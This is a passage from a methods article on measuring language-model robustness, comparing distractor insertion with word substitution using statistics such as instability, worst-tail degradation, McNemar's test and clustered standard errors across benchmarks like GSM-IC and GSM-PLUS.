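An attack stops and counts as a success the first time the model fails, so its success rate, like macro accuracy, depends on how many variants are tried. If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing each variant, an attack succeeds 10% of the time when it can try one variant, 65% when it can try ten, and 98.5% when it can try 40, even though the model is equally robust in all three cases.

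On GSM-IC, the same answers give very different worst-case and average scores. Code-davinci-002 solved 95 of the 100 seed questions, but it solved every variant of at most six of those. An attacker who could choose among the existing variants would therefore have had a success rate of at least 94%, while average accuracy over the fixed set fell by 22.6 points.

A real attack's success rate also depends on which replacement words it may use and how thoroughly it searches. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked one BERT model on one set of Yelp reviews, using the same greedy search with different sources of replacements. The success rate was 39.5% with a word embedding, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet, another database of word meanings. With the embedding, a search that took the words in random order queried the model 61 times per review and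 succeeded on 29.9% of reviews. The search that used the most queries made about 20,000 per review and succeeded on 47.2%.

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports that attacks succeeded less often under stricter rules. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time with a larger list of synonyms, looser filters and no limit on the number of swaps or queries.

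Comparing a 40% attack success rate with a 10-point drop on a fixed test set therefore can't show whether word swaps or distractors do more harm. A valid comparison must either average results over fixed variants for both, or run a search for both with the same number of candidates and queries.

### Changes that cancel out

Even a fair average can hide large changes in individual results. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models by inserting meaningless text. They made a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm", and removed any that were too close to common English. They combined these into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and placed one before each question as a separate message.

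The questions came from four existing tests: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (questions about single facts). The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of the ten texts, giving 20 answers in each condition. The models ran with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off.

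Write *p*ᵢ₀ for the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly on its own, and *p*ᵢⱼ for its chance after text *j*. With *M* texts, the change for that question is:

Δᵢ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ₀

*Instability* is the average size of the change over all *N* questions, ignoring its direction:

INS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses:

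WTD = −(average of Δᵢ over the worst-affected 10% of questions)

Suppose a model's correct answers out of 20 fall from 18 to 8 on one question and rise from 8 to 18 on another. The changes are −50 and +50 percentage points, so average accuracy stays the same, but instability over the two questions is 50 points.

These are the results on MMLU-Pro for six of the eight models, in percentage points except for the first column:

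| Model | Accuracy alone | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Across all four tests, average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions. The most improved and most degraded tenths accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

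Some models' average scores did change, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from the pseudo-words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA. An ordinary accuracy score would have shown both changes.

One of GPT-5.4's failures suggests that meaningless text can stop a model from correcting an early mistake. Asked for 22 / 2 + 9, the model began with the wrong option, 19, whether or not the pseudo-words were there. Without them, it calculated 20 in its explanation and corrected itself, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation, so a model with reasoning switched off could choose an option before doing the calculation.

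### Subtracting the noise

Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero even if the pseudo-words had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 16 points from chance alone. Instability counts these chance differences in either direction, and worst-tail degradation selects the largest drops.

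Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor from the answers to the unaltered questions. For each question, they randomly drew one imitation baseline and ten imitation "context" groups from the same 20 answers, then calculated both measures on them. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the observed score. GPT-5.4's observed worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro was 36.8 points, of which 10.6 was noise. GPT-5.5's was 20.6 points, of which about half (again 10.6) was noise.

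Subtraction is a rough correction, because real effects and noise don't simply add up. The researchers therefore also tried a split-sample method, which uses half of the answers to pick the worst-affected tenth of questions and the other half to measure their loss. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. The estimated loss was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.9 to 38.1, and 12.0 for GPT-5.5. For all eight models on MMLU-Pro, the split-sample estimates were higher than the subtracted ones, so the main results probably understate the damage slightly.

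The split-sample method is the better choice for most testers because it is simple and also works for other statistics that use the same answers twice. For example, in one version of their calculation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change when they measured both from the same answers, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers.

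### Different models, different questions

Different models got worse on almost entirely different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged 0.00. Two models' worst-affected 10% of questions overlapped, on average, by the equivalent of about 8 questions out of 50, compared with 5 expected by chance.

Noise can push a correlation towards zero, so the researchers checked how consistent each model's changes were. They split each model's answers in half and correlated the two sets of changes, which gave correlations between 0.60 and 0.87 on MMLU-Pro. At this level of reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have been measured as at least 0.22.

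A tester can't assume that questions vulnerable for one model will be vulnerable for another. Ambiguous wording didn't explain which questions were vulnerable, since results changed no more on questions that three judge models flagged as ambiguous than on others. The model's own uncertainty slightly helped predict how much the result on a question would change, but not whether it would improve or worsen.

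The same model's changes were somewhat more predictable from one type of text to another. When the researchers replaced the pseudo-words with random tokens, web pages or earlier questions and answers, GPT-5.4's changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.37 between types.

### Length and reasoning effort

As few as ten tokens of pseudo-words produced measurable instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising as the text grew to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Across questions, GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with its changes with 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with its changes with 10,000. Results from a short distractor are therefore of little use for predicting which questions a long one will affect.

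When reasoning was switched from off to low effort, GPT-5.4's instability and worst-tail degradation both fell sharply, to about the level of GPT-5.5, and its accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Moving from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further for either model. The older GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but prompting it to think step by step reduced worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The improvement may be smaller on SimpleQA because reasoning can correct an arithmetic slip but is less likely to help a model recall a fact.

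The headline figure of 26.2 points is for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, so it is not a reliable forecast for the same model at the settings people use for hard problems.

### Repeat the unchanged question

In most robustness tests, the model answers each version of a question only once. If a model has probability *p* of solving a question, two independent answers to the same text will differ in correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, that is 18%, so an 18% flip rate between the original and altered questions may reflect only random variation in the model's answers.

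Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero doesn't guarantee the same answers on every run. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with identical commands and zero temperature. Rounding errors made 1.3% of the answers switch between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, up to 2.8% switched.

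Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In a one-word true-or-false test at temperature zero, a model that had a 51% chance of the right answer is right every time, and one that had a 49% chance is wrong every time. In a robustness test, a shift of two percentage points can therefore look like a complete reversal. Asking each question several times is safer. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

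If the model chooses from listed options, a tester can avoid sampling noise by reading its probability for the correct option. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, and it isn't possible with most companies' models.

Repeated runs show whether an alteration affected the answers, but not whether its content caused the effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment on 100 patient descriptions, 14 of 24 effects exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

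The comparison is fair only if both edits change about the same amount of text. On one question about treatment, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase matched for the amount of text changed is therefore the baseline for a substitution test, just as neutral filler of equal length is for an insertion test. When paraphrasing is itself being tested, the baseline has to be repeats of the seed question.

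### Compare pairs, then group them by seed question

Because each variant has its own seed question, a tester can compare the two directly instead of comparing average scores, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. For a single variant per question, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. It compares *b*, the number of answers that flipped from right to wrong, with *c*, the number that flipped from wrong to right. If the alteration made no difference to accuracy, each flip was equally likely to go in either direction.

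McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the 18 losses and 5 gains in Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5. Treating the two scores as separate samples instead gives the 1.3-point drop a standard error of 0.73 points, so the drop is not significant.

The test detects a change in accuracy, so it misses flips that cancel out. Kübler and colleagues, who developed their version to check whether compressing a model makes it worse, show why both the flip rate and the change in accuracy matter. Two lower-precision versions of Llama-3.1 8B changed the correctness of 8.7% and 9.0% of answers. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second was 0.8 points less accurate, a far larger drop than chance would explain.

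McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several variants share a seed question, as Kutakh's did. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which has 250 school arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping them by problem gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping tripled the standard error.

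With *m* variants per seed question and a correlation of ρ between the results on variants of the same question, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of:

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The standard error of GSM-IC's 72.4% result is 0.7 points if its 4,000 variants are treated as independent. If the correlation between results on variants of the same question (ρ) were 0.3, the true standard error would be about 2.5 points. Adding new seed questions would reduce it, but writing another 40 variants of each existing question would barely help.

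A simple way to handle pairing and grouping together is to reduce each seed question to one number, *d*ᵢ, its average score on the variants minus its average score on repeats of the original. The standard error of the overall change is then:

SE = √(Var(*d*ᵢ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of seed questions, not the number of variants or answers. The change is significant at the usual level if it is more than about twice this standard error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that counting repeated answers as separate observations understates the standard error. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, if a tester tried ten kinds of alteration on ten models, about five of the hundred results would look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*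 (2026) recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates the shared difficulty of each group and can handle many models.

Pairing and repeating work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest difference between two typical models that HumanEval's 164 programming problems can detect. It was 11 points with one answer per problem and no pairing, 8 points with either improvement alone, and between 2 and 4 points with both. The same reasoning applies to a model's scores on seed questions and variants.

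### Floors and ceilings

A model with low initial accuracy has little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 point, the second lowest of the eight models, but it answered 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with. If a model answers every seed question correctly, its answers can only change from right to wrong.

Strong models also have an advantage on any measure of consistency. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 24 versions of each question, varying the wording, examples, temperature and formatting. They counted a question as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across models and six test sets. The researchers concluded that robustness mostly comes with mastery of a task and may deserve less separate attention.

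Some of that relationship is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right has few chances to give inconsistent answers. The researchers allowed for this by calculating how consistent a model would be if its errors were independent. On IMDB reviews, where all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, independent errors would give a consistency of 33% to 54%, but the actual consistency was 81% to 94%. The models' errors were therefore concentrated on a few reviews. This is encouraging about the other reviews, but the same pattern would appear if certain reviews were hard for a model in any wording.

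Their results also give a strong reason to keep measuring robustness separately from accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Comparing models with similar seed accuracy, as here, is the cleanest way to avoid floor and ceiling effects. If no such models are available, a tester can group the seed questions by how often the model solves them on repeated runs, and compare within each group. The runs used for grouping should be separate from those used to measure the change, or the same chance variation will affect both.

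### Measures that suit both designs

The average change per seed question, *d*ᵢ, works equally well for insertion and substitution. It compares each answer with that variant's own key, so it still works when a problem's numbers and answer have changed. The two flip rates also work in that case, provided that a tester reports each direction separately and compares them with the flips between repeats. The formulas for instability and worst-tail degradation use only the chance of a correct answer, so they aren't specific to pseudo-words.

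Other measures need more care:

| Measure | Condition for comparing the two designs |
|---|---|
| Macro accuracy | The same number of variants per seed question in both |
| Agreement between answers | Only variants that keep the original answer, which rules out new numbers |
| Relative performance drop | The same seed questions, with seed accuracy reported |
| Attack success rate | The same number of candidates and queries, and an audit of the successes |

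The last condition is the hardest to meet because an attack that inserts text can choose from far more possible changes than one that substitutes words, even when both use the same number of queries.

If both designs use the same seed questions, the tester can subtract one change in score from the other for each question and calculate the standard error of that difference in the same way. A question that loses 20 points with a distractor and 5 with a synonym contributes 15. This directly tests whether distraction does more harm than rewording. Finding that only one drop is significant doesn't establish that, because a drop of 6 points may just pass the threshold while a drop of 5 just misses it.

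## Running both designs on the same questions

Few published scores allow a direct comparison of the two designs. For example, GSM-IC's distractors and TextFooler's swaps were tested on different questions and different models, and only the swaps were found by searching for changes that altered the model's prediction. In a matched test, the tester writes both kinds of variant for every seed question, gives them to the same models with the same prompt, and audits them all the same way.

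The tester also has to report the dose, meaning how much of the text each variant changes. Golsefid, who applied several kinds of change to the same 100 GSM8K questions, measured it as:

dose = 1 − 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of characters that match between the seed question and the variant, and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Suppose a problem has 300 characters. Adding 300 irrelevant ones gives a dose of 1 − 600/900, or 0.33. Replacing 100 of the original characters gives 1 − 400/600, which is also 0.33. Only the second variant has lost any of the original wording, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equally hard. It is clearer to report the number of words changed and the number added separately. Golsefid also sorted variants into five levels of severity, but the boundaries between levels depend on the kind of change, so a level-3 paraphrase and a level-3 distractor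 need not have the same dose.

The same audit can be stricter for one design than for the other. Golsefid used a language model to check that each paraphrase and each lengthened problem still implied the original text. A variant that keeps every original sentence will normally pass this check, even if the added sentence changes the answer. Golsefid therefore relied almost entirely on another check to catch faulty distractors, in which a model judged whether the added text was irrelevant. Asking people to answer the variants blind is fairer, because they do the same task for both designs.

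### Eight versions of each GSM8K question

GSM-PLUS (2024) comes close to a matched test on a large scale. Li and colleagues made eight variants of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, 10,552 in all, and tested 25 models on them. In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. She therefore sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and makes $18 a day.

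| Change | Edit to the egg problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 16, 3, 4 and $2 become 20, 5, 6 and $3 | $27 |
| More digits | 16 and 4 become 1,600 and 400 | $2,394 |
| Fractions and decimals | Three eggs become "1/4" and $2 becomes $2.50 | $20, if she eats a quarter of the eggs |
| Extra step | Janet also uses two eggs in a hair mask | $14 |
| Reversed question | The problem gives the $18 and asks for the price of an egg | $2 |
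| Rephrasing | New sentences state the same facts | $18 |
| Distractor | Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | $18 |
| Missing fact | The number of eggs laid disappears | None |

Only rephrasing and distractors are meant to keep the original answer, so they give the cleanest comparison of substitution with insertion. In this example, the original problem has 52 words, the rephrased version has 51, and the distractor adds 24.

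The added sentence about the parrot is relevant to the calculation, even though its effects cancel out. Janet has two fewer eggs until the neighbour replaces them, so a solver has to calculate 16 − 3 − 4 − 2 + 2 or notice that the last two steps cancel. The sentence also starts much like the one about the hair mask. A model that overlooks the neighbour's gift will answer $14, but it may have failed to follow a series of events rather than failed to ignore useless information. A sentence such as "Janet's parrot is two years old" would test distraction more directly, because it adds the parrot and a number without changing how many eggs Janet has.

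Other distractors in GSM-PLUS leave the relevant quantities unchanged. In one problem, Jack has $100, and Sophia gives him a fifth of her own $100. The distractor is that she then spends $30 of her remaining money on a book. The correct answer is that Jack has $120, but MAmmoTH-13B, a model trained to solve mathematics problems by writing code, answered 69.8. It subtracted both the $30 and the fraction 1/5 from Jack's $100. Anyone who reuses GSM-PLUS should label each distractor as cancelling or irrelevant and score the two groups separately.

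GPT-4 drafted all the variants, and human annotators corrected 18.85% of them. The table shows the share of drafts that passed for each kind of change, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting on variants of 120 randomly chosen seed questions.

| Change | Drafts that passed | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote over five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed questions) | – | 74.2% | 76.7% |
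| New numbers | 91.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| More digits | 92.6% | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| Fractions and decimals | 84.2% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Extra step | 75.8% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Reversed question | 29.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Rephrasing | 97.5% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Distractor | 88.3% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| Missing fact | 87.8% | 40.8% | 40.0% |

The corrections matter a great deal for the comparison because annotators rejected nearly 12% of the distractor drafts but only 2.5% of the rephrased ones. If the faulty drafts had stayed in and models had lost credit for all of them, the faults alone would have created a gap of about nine points between the two designs, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap on the corrected variants. The annotators' judgments were also imperfect. When at least three annotators checked the same variant, they agreed about 90% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which allows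 for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.567.

With one answer per question, the nine-point gap is 11 questions out of 120. That is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as separate samples, so it could be chance. With voting, the gap grows to 19 points, which is over three standard errors. Voting raised the score on rephrased questions by eight points but didn't help with distractors, which suggests GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to repeat the same mistake when a distractor misled it. On GSM-IC, however, voting over 20 answers recovered much of the loss.

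The pattern was similar across the 25 models, all now long out of date. Three 13-billion-parameter mathematics models lost 39% to 44% of their original accuracy when distractors were added, or about 25 to 32 percentage points. The paper gives a loss of 31.8% for a fourth, Abel-13B, in one place and 16.1% in another, but the smaller figure may be an average over several kinds of change. Most models did about as well on rephrased questions as on the originals, and replacing numbers also had little effect.

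Li and colleagues found the result for rephrasing somewhat surprising. A possible reason for it is that GPT-4's rewriting can make a problem easier to read. In the original egg problem, Janet bakes muffins for her friends "every day with four". GPT-4 changed this to a plainer statement that she uses four to bake them. Li and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to keep its edits small. GSM-PLUS therefore compares fairly gentle rewordings with distractors meant to confuse.

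Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Plus-BN*, translated the set into Bangla and tested six newer open-weight models. On the seed questions, Qwen3-32B scored 14.0% when asked directly and 76.3% when told to think step by step, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90.2% to 66.9%. Prompt effects this large would obscure most differences between kinds of change, and they are a good reason to check whether the scoring program reads the answers correctly. The paper also describes all eight variants as keeping the seed question's answer, but most do not. Scoring every variant against the original key would therefore mark many correct answers wrong.

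### Newer models on matched questions

Golsefid's results are more recent and less uniform. In this table, the seed scores are plain accuracy, and the others are weighted by dose.

| Model | Seed questions | Paraphrases | Irrelevant sentences | On-topic padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
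| phi4-mini | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Only gpt-4o-mini followed the GSM-PLUS pattern. Its accuracy fell below 80% of its baseline even with the mildest level of irrelevant text. The other three models did about as well with irrelevant sentences as without them. Two of them scored three or four points lower on paraphrases than on irrelevant sentences, but with 100 seed questions that difference could easily be chance.

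These are the newest models tested in a matched comparison of this kind, and none of them is a leading model today. No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on both audited distractors and audited rewordings of the same questions. School arithmetic would be a poor choice for such a study, because o4-mini already scored near the maximum on it.

Small losses in English may not carry over to other languages either. On Bangla problems, *DAGGER* reports that distractors lowered the scores of models specialised in reasoning by 14.2 to 19.9 points, even though those models wrote about five times as much text as ordinary ones. Sentences about someone or something related to the main character lowered scores the most.

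### How the ranking can reverse

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the GSM-PLUS result. They compared two kinds of typing error with conversational filler such as "um" and "you know", using 1,000 questions from each of four test sets. This table gives the GSM8K results when the changes affected 10% of the words.

| Model | Seed questions | Filler | Neighbouring key | Letters swapped |
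|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.9% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 37.8% | 27.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 84.0% | 70.6% | 56.9% |

Raising the rate to 30% made the typing errors far more damaging, but filler still had almost no effect. This compares a harsh substitution with about the weakest insertion possible. "Um" contains no number and has nothing to do with the problem, much like the number-free filler that lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by one point in Qu and Gomes's experiment. GSM-PLUS instead compared a gentle substitution with a strong insertion.

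Invalid variants also exaggerate the damage from typing errors. If a program swaps the digits of 16 in the egg problem, Janet's ducks lay 61 eggs and she makes $108, but the answer key still says $18. In a sample of 237 results with swapped characters, all from questions the models had originally solved, 77% of answers were marked wrong when the swap was in a number and 33% when it wasn't. Some answers in the first group were presumably correct for the altered question. The 33% shows that misspelled words also cause mistakes, but a fair test would keep the numbers unchanged.

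It is hard to say how large that harm is. In the main experiment, swapping letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 28 points. In a separate control experiment on 500 GSM8K questions, with the same error rate, it lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.2%. That gap is much too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the two experiments. In the control experiment, neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy to 64.2%, and neutral padding of the same length lowered it to 66.2%. These results alone would not show that substitution does more harm than insertion.

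Another of their experiments used GSM-IC problems, which already contain an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the part needed for the answer lowered four models' scores by an average of 21.0 points, while swapping letters in an irrelevant passage of equal length lowered them by 2.5. The same substitution can therefore have a large or small effect depending on where it is made, and a study that places its changes at random mixes the two effects.

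The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with typing errors but not with filler, so their results don't show which of the two lowers this model's score more. On 100 GSM8K questions, swapped letters lowered its score from 97% to 82% with reasoning switched off and from 96% to 73% with high reasoning effort. The larger loss with reasoning may well be due to chance, because the sample is small.

Even inserting only punctuation can lower a model's accuracy if it breaks up the sentences. In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) scattered random punctuation marks through GSM8K problems without changing any words. When the number of marks was half the number of words, all eight models did worse. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.7% to 35.6% for Gemma-2-2B. Zhu and colleagues had placed their filler at natural pauses, where it interrupts the sentences much less.

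Results also depend on which part of the prompt the tester alters. *PromptBench*, a test suite from 2023, attacks prompts by changing characters, words, sentences or overall phrasing. It alters the instruction, such as a request to classify a review, and leaves the review alone. Swapping words lowered scores more than adding irrelevant text to the end of the instruction. This doesn't contradict GSM-PLUS, which changed the problems. One instruction applies to every question in a test, so a swap that obscures it can lower the score on all of them, whereas a distractor in one problem can affect only that problem. The number of different instructions also limits the result's precision, however many questions follow each one.

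*PromptBench* also used search methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to choose its word swaps, and search alone can reverse which type of change looks more harmful. If a model fails on 10% of distractors and 3% of word swaps, distractors will look more harmful in a fixed test set. But an attack that can try 40 independent word swaps on each question would succeed on about 70% of the questions.

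A ranking can also come from noise. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested several changes on one very small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. Their table shows exactly correct answers rising from 1.1% to 1.3% with distractors and falling to 1.0% with rephrasing, although they write that distractors caused the sharpest fall in accuracy. Accuracy that starts near 1% has little room to fall. Their combined robustness score was 0.73 or 0.74 for every change, but the formula gives at least 0.6 to any model whose measured accuracy stays the same, including one that is always wrong.

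### Whether robustness carries over

One way to find out whether the two kinds of robustness go together is to train a model against one kind of change and test it on both. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained models to write misleading hints and to solve problems in spite of them. For each mathematics problem, the model answers eight times without a hint. It then writes two hints and answers eight more times with each. The reward for a hint is the fall in the model's success rate:

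reward = *p*(problem) − *p*(problem with hint)

If the model solves the problem 7 times out of 8 alone and 3 times out of 8 with the hint, the reward for the hint is 0.5. If it solves the problem only once out of 8 alone, the reward can't exceed 0.125. The largest rewards are therefore for problems that the model can solve alone but a hint can make it get wrong. The training also rewards the model for correct answers, with and without hints.

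The table compares Qwen3-4B before training, after Seirênes, and after InT, a method that uses reference solutions to locate errors in the model's reasoning. The first two rows use the edited competition problems from MATH-Perturb. The other rows give the loss caused by distractors, so lower is better.

| Test | Before | Seirênes | InT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited problems, same method (accuracy) | 93.9 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
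| Edited problems, method broken (accuracy) | 73.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |
| School arithmetic (loss) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 7.39 |
| MMLU (loss) | 9.39 | 4.91 | 8.25 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science (loss) | 19.03 | 16.21 | 17.92 |

Training against distracting text also raised accuracy on edited problems, but the gain may reflect better mathematics in general rather than greater robustness. Seirênes raised the model's average on seven unaltered test sets from 47.8 to 58.0. The first two rows report only accuracy, so separating the two explanations would require the model's scores on the original versions of the edited problems. The edits also change the correct answers, so they don't isolate sensitivity to wording.

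A fairer comparison would include a model given the same amount of ordinary training without hints. Zhang and colleagues trained such models, and the best of them averaged 53.7 on the unaltered test sets, but the robustness comparison left them out.

The benefit didn't even extend to every insertion test. Seirênes nearly halved the loss on MMLU but made no difference on school arithmetic, where the distractors are irrelevant sentences like those in GSM-IC. Its training hints were mostly half-true steps towards a wrong solution, and learning to reject those may not help a model ignore an irrelevant fact.

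InT gives mixed evidence that the two kinds of robustness do not always occur together. It improved accuracy on both sets of edited problems, yet the loss from distractors more than doubled in school arithmetic, though it fell slightly on the other two tests.

Correlations across models are no more conclusive. The comparison covers five versions of Qwen3-4B, including two not in the table. After averaging over each kind of test, accuracy on edited problems and loss from distractors have a correlation of −0.72, as one would expect if models with one kind of robustness tended to have the other. Without Seirênes, the correlation is +0.34. Among Golsefid's four models, the correlation between the loss on paraphrases and the loss on irrelevant sentences is about −0.1. With so few models, adding one more could completely change any of these figures.

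No larger study of this question appears to exist. Such a study would need many models with similar accuracy on the seed questions, because stronger models tend to do better on both kinds of variant, which alone would produce a correlation. The tester could then correlate the models' average accuracy losses under the two designs and check whether each model does worse on the same questions under both.

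Noise would weaken any correlation that this study found. If ρ is the true correlation, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measured changes, the expected result is:

observed correlation = ρ × √(*r*₁*r*₂)

The split-half check from the pseudo-word experiment can estimate these reliabilities, after a correction for using only half the answers. If both reliabilities were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Reliability would probably be lower with one answer per variant, so the two kinds of robustness could be related even if the measured correlation were weak.

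## Finding out why the model failed

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what went wrong in any particular answer. A model that fails the Jessica problem after a change may have used the distractor, misread a new word, or made a mistake it would have made anyway. To tell these apart, a tester can read the model's working, form a hypothesis about the error, and test that hypothesis by changing one more thing in the text. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also alter its internal activity and see whether the right answer returns.

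### Sorting the errors

The correct answer to the Jessica problem is 24. Suppose the tester has either added GSM-IC's sentence about the father, whose age twenty years ago was three times Jessica's, or replaced "six years older than Claire" with "six years Claire's senior". Different mistakes lead to different answers:

| Error | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant number used | 24 − 20 | 4 |
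| Wrong problem solved | The father's present age: 3 × 4 + 20 | 32 |
| Swapped word misread | "Senior" taken to mean younger: 18 − 6 | 12 |
| Necessary step left out | 20 + 6 | 26 |
| Arithmetic slip | 18 + 6 = 23 | 23 |

The last two errors don't involve anything from the altered text, but the alteration may still have caused them. GPT-5.4 failed to correct an early mistake when pseudo-words came before the question, even though they never appeared in its calculation. The tester therefore has to count these errors in repeated answers to the seed question too. If 26 appears in 2 of 20 answers to the seed question and 8 of 20 answers to the variant, the distractor is probably making the model skip a step.

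Sorting failures by type of distractor can also suggest a cause. In *DAGGER*, error rates were 46% to 94% when the distractor gave a quantity belonging to a related person or thing, which suggests that the models often attributed quantities to the wrong person or thing.

A model's written working can only suggest why it failed, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 written solutions and found 24 that had a correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. In 22 of them, the error didn't undermine the argument for the answer. In one of the other two, the model correctly said that a violin's resonance frequency would go down, but its argument was about the amplitude. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), an experimental model wrote only a line about canned peas before correctly answering a problem about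 the bones of sharks and bass.

### A worked example with a distractor

Suppose a model often fails the Jessica problem when the sentence about the father is added, and its working often includes the 20 or the 3. The cause might be the numbers, the mention of ages, or the extra length. To find out, the tester can write sentences of about the same length that share some of these features, and give the model each version of the problem 20 times. The counts here are invented.

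| Sentence added before the question | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| "Claire's father likes to walk along the river on Sunday mornings when it is dry." | 19 |
| "Claire's father takes the number 20 bus to work and gets off at stop 3." | 18 |
| "Many years ago, the age of Claire's father was a multiple of Jessica's age." | 17 |
| "Twenty years ago, the age of Claire's father is 3 times of Jessica's age." | 7 |

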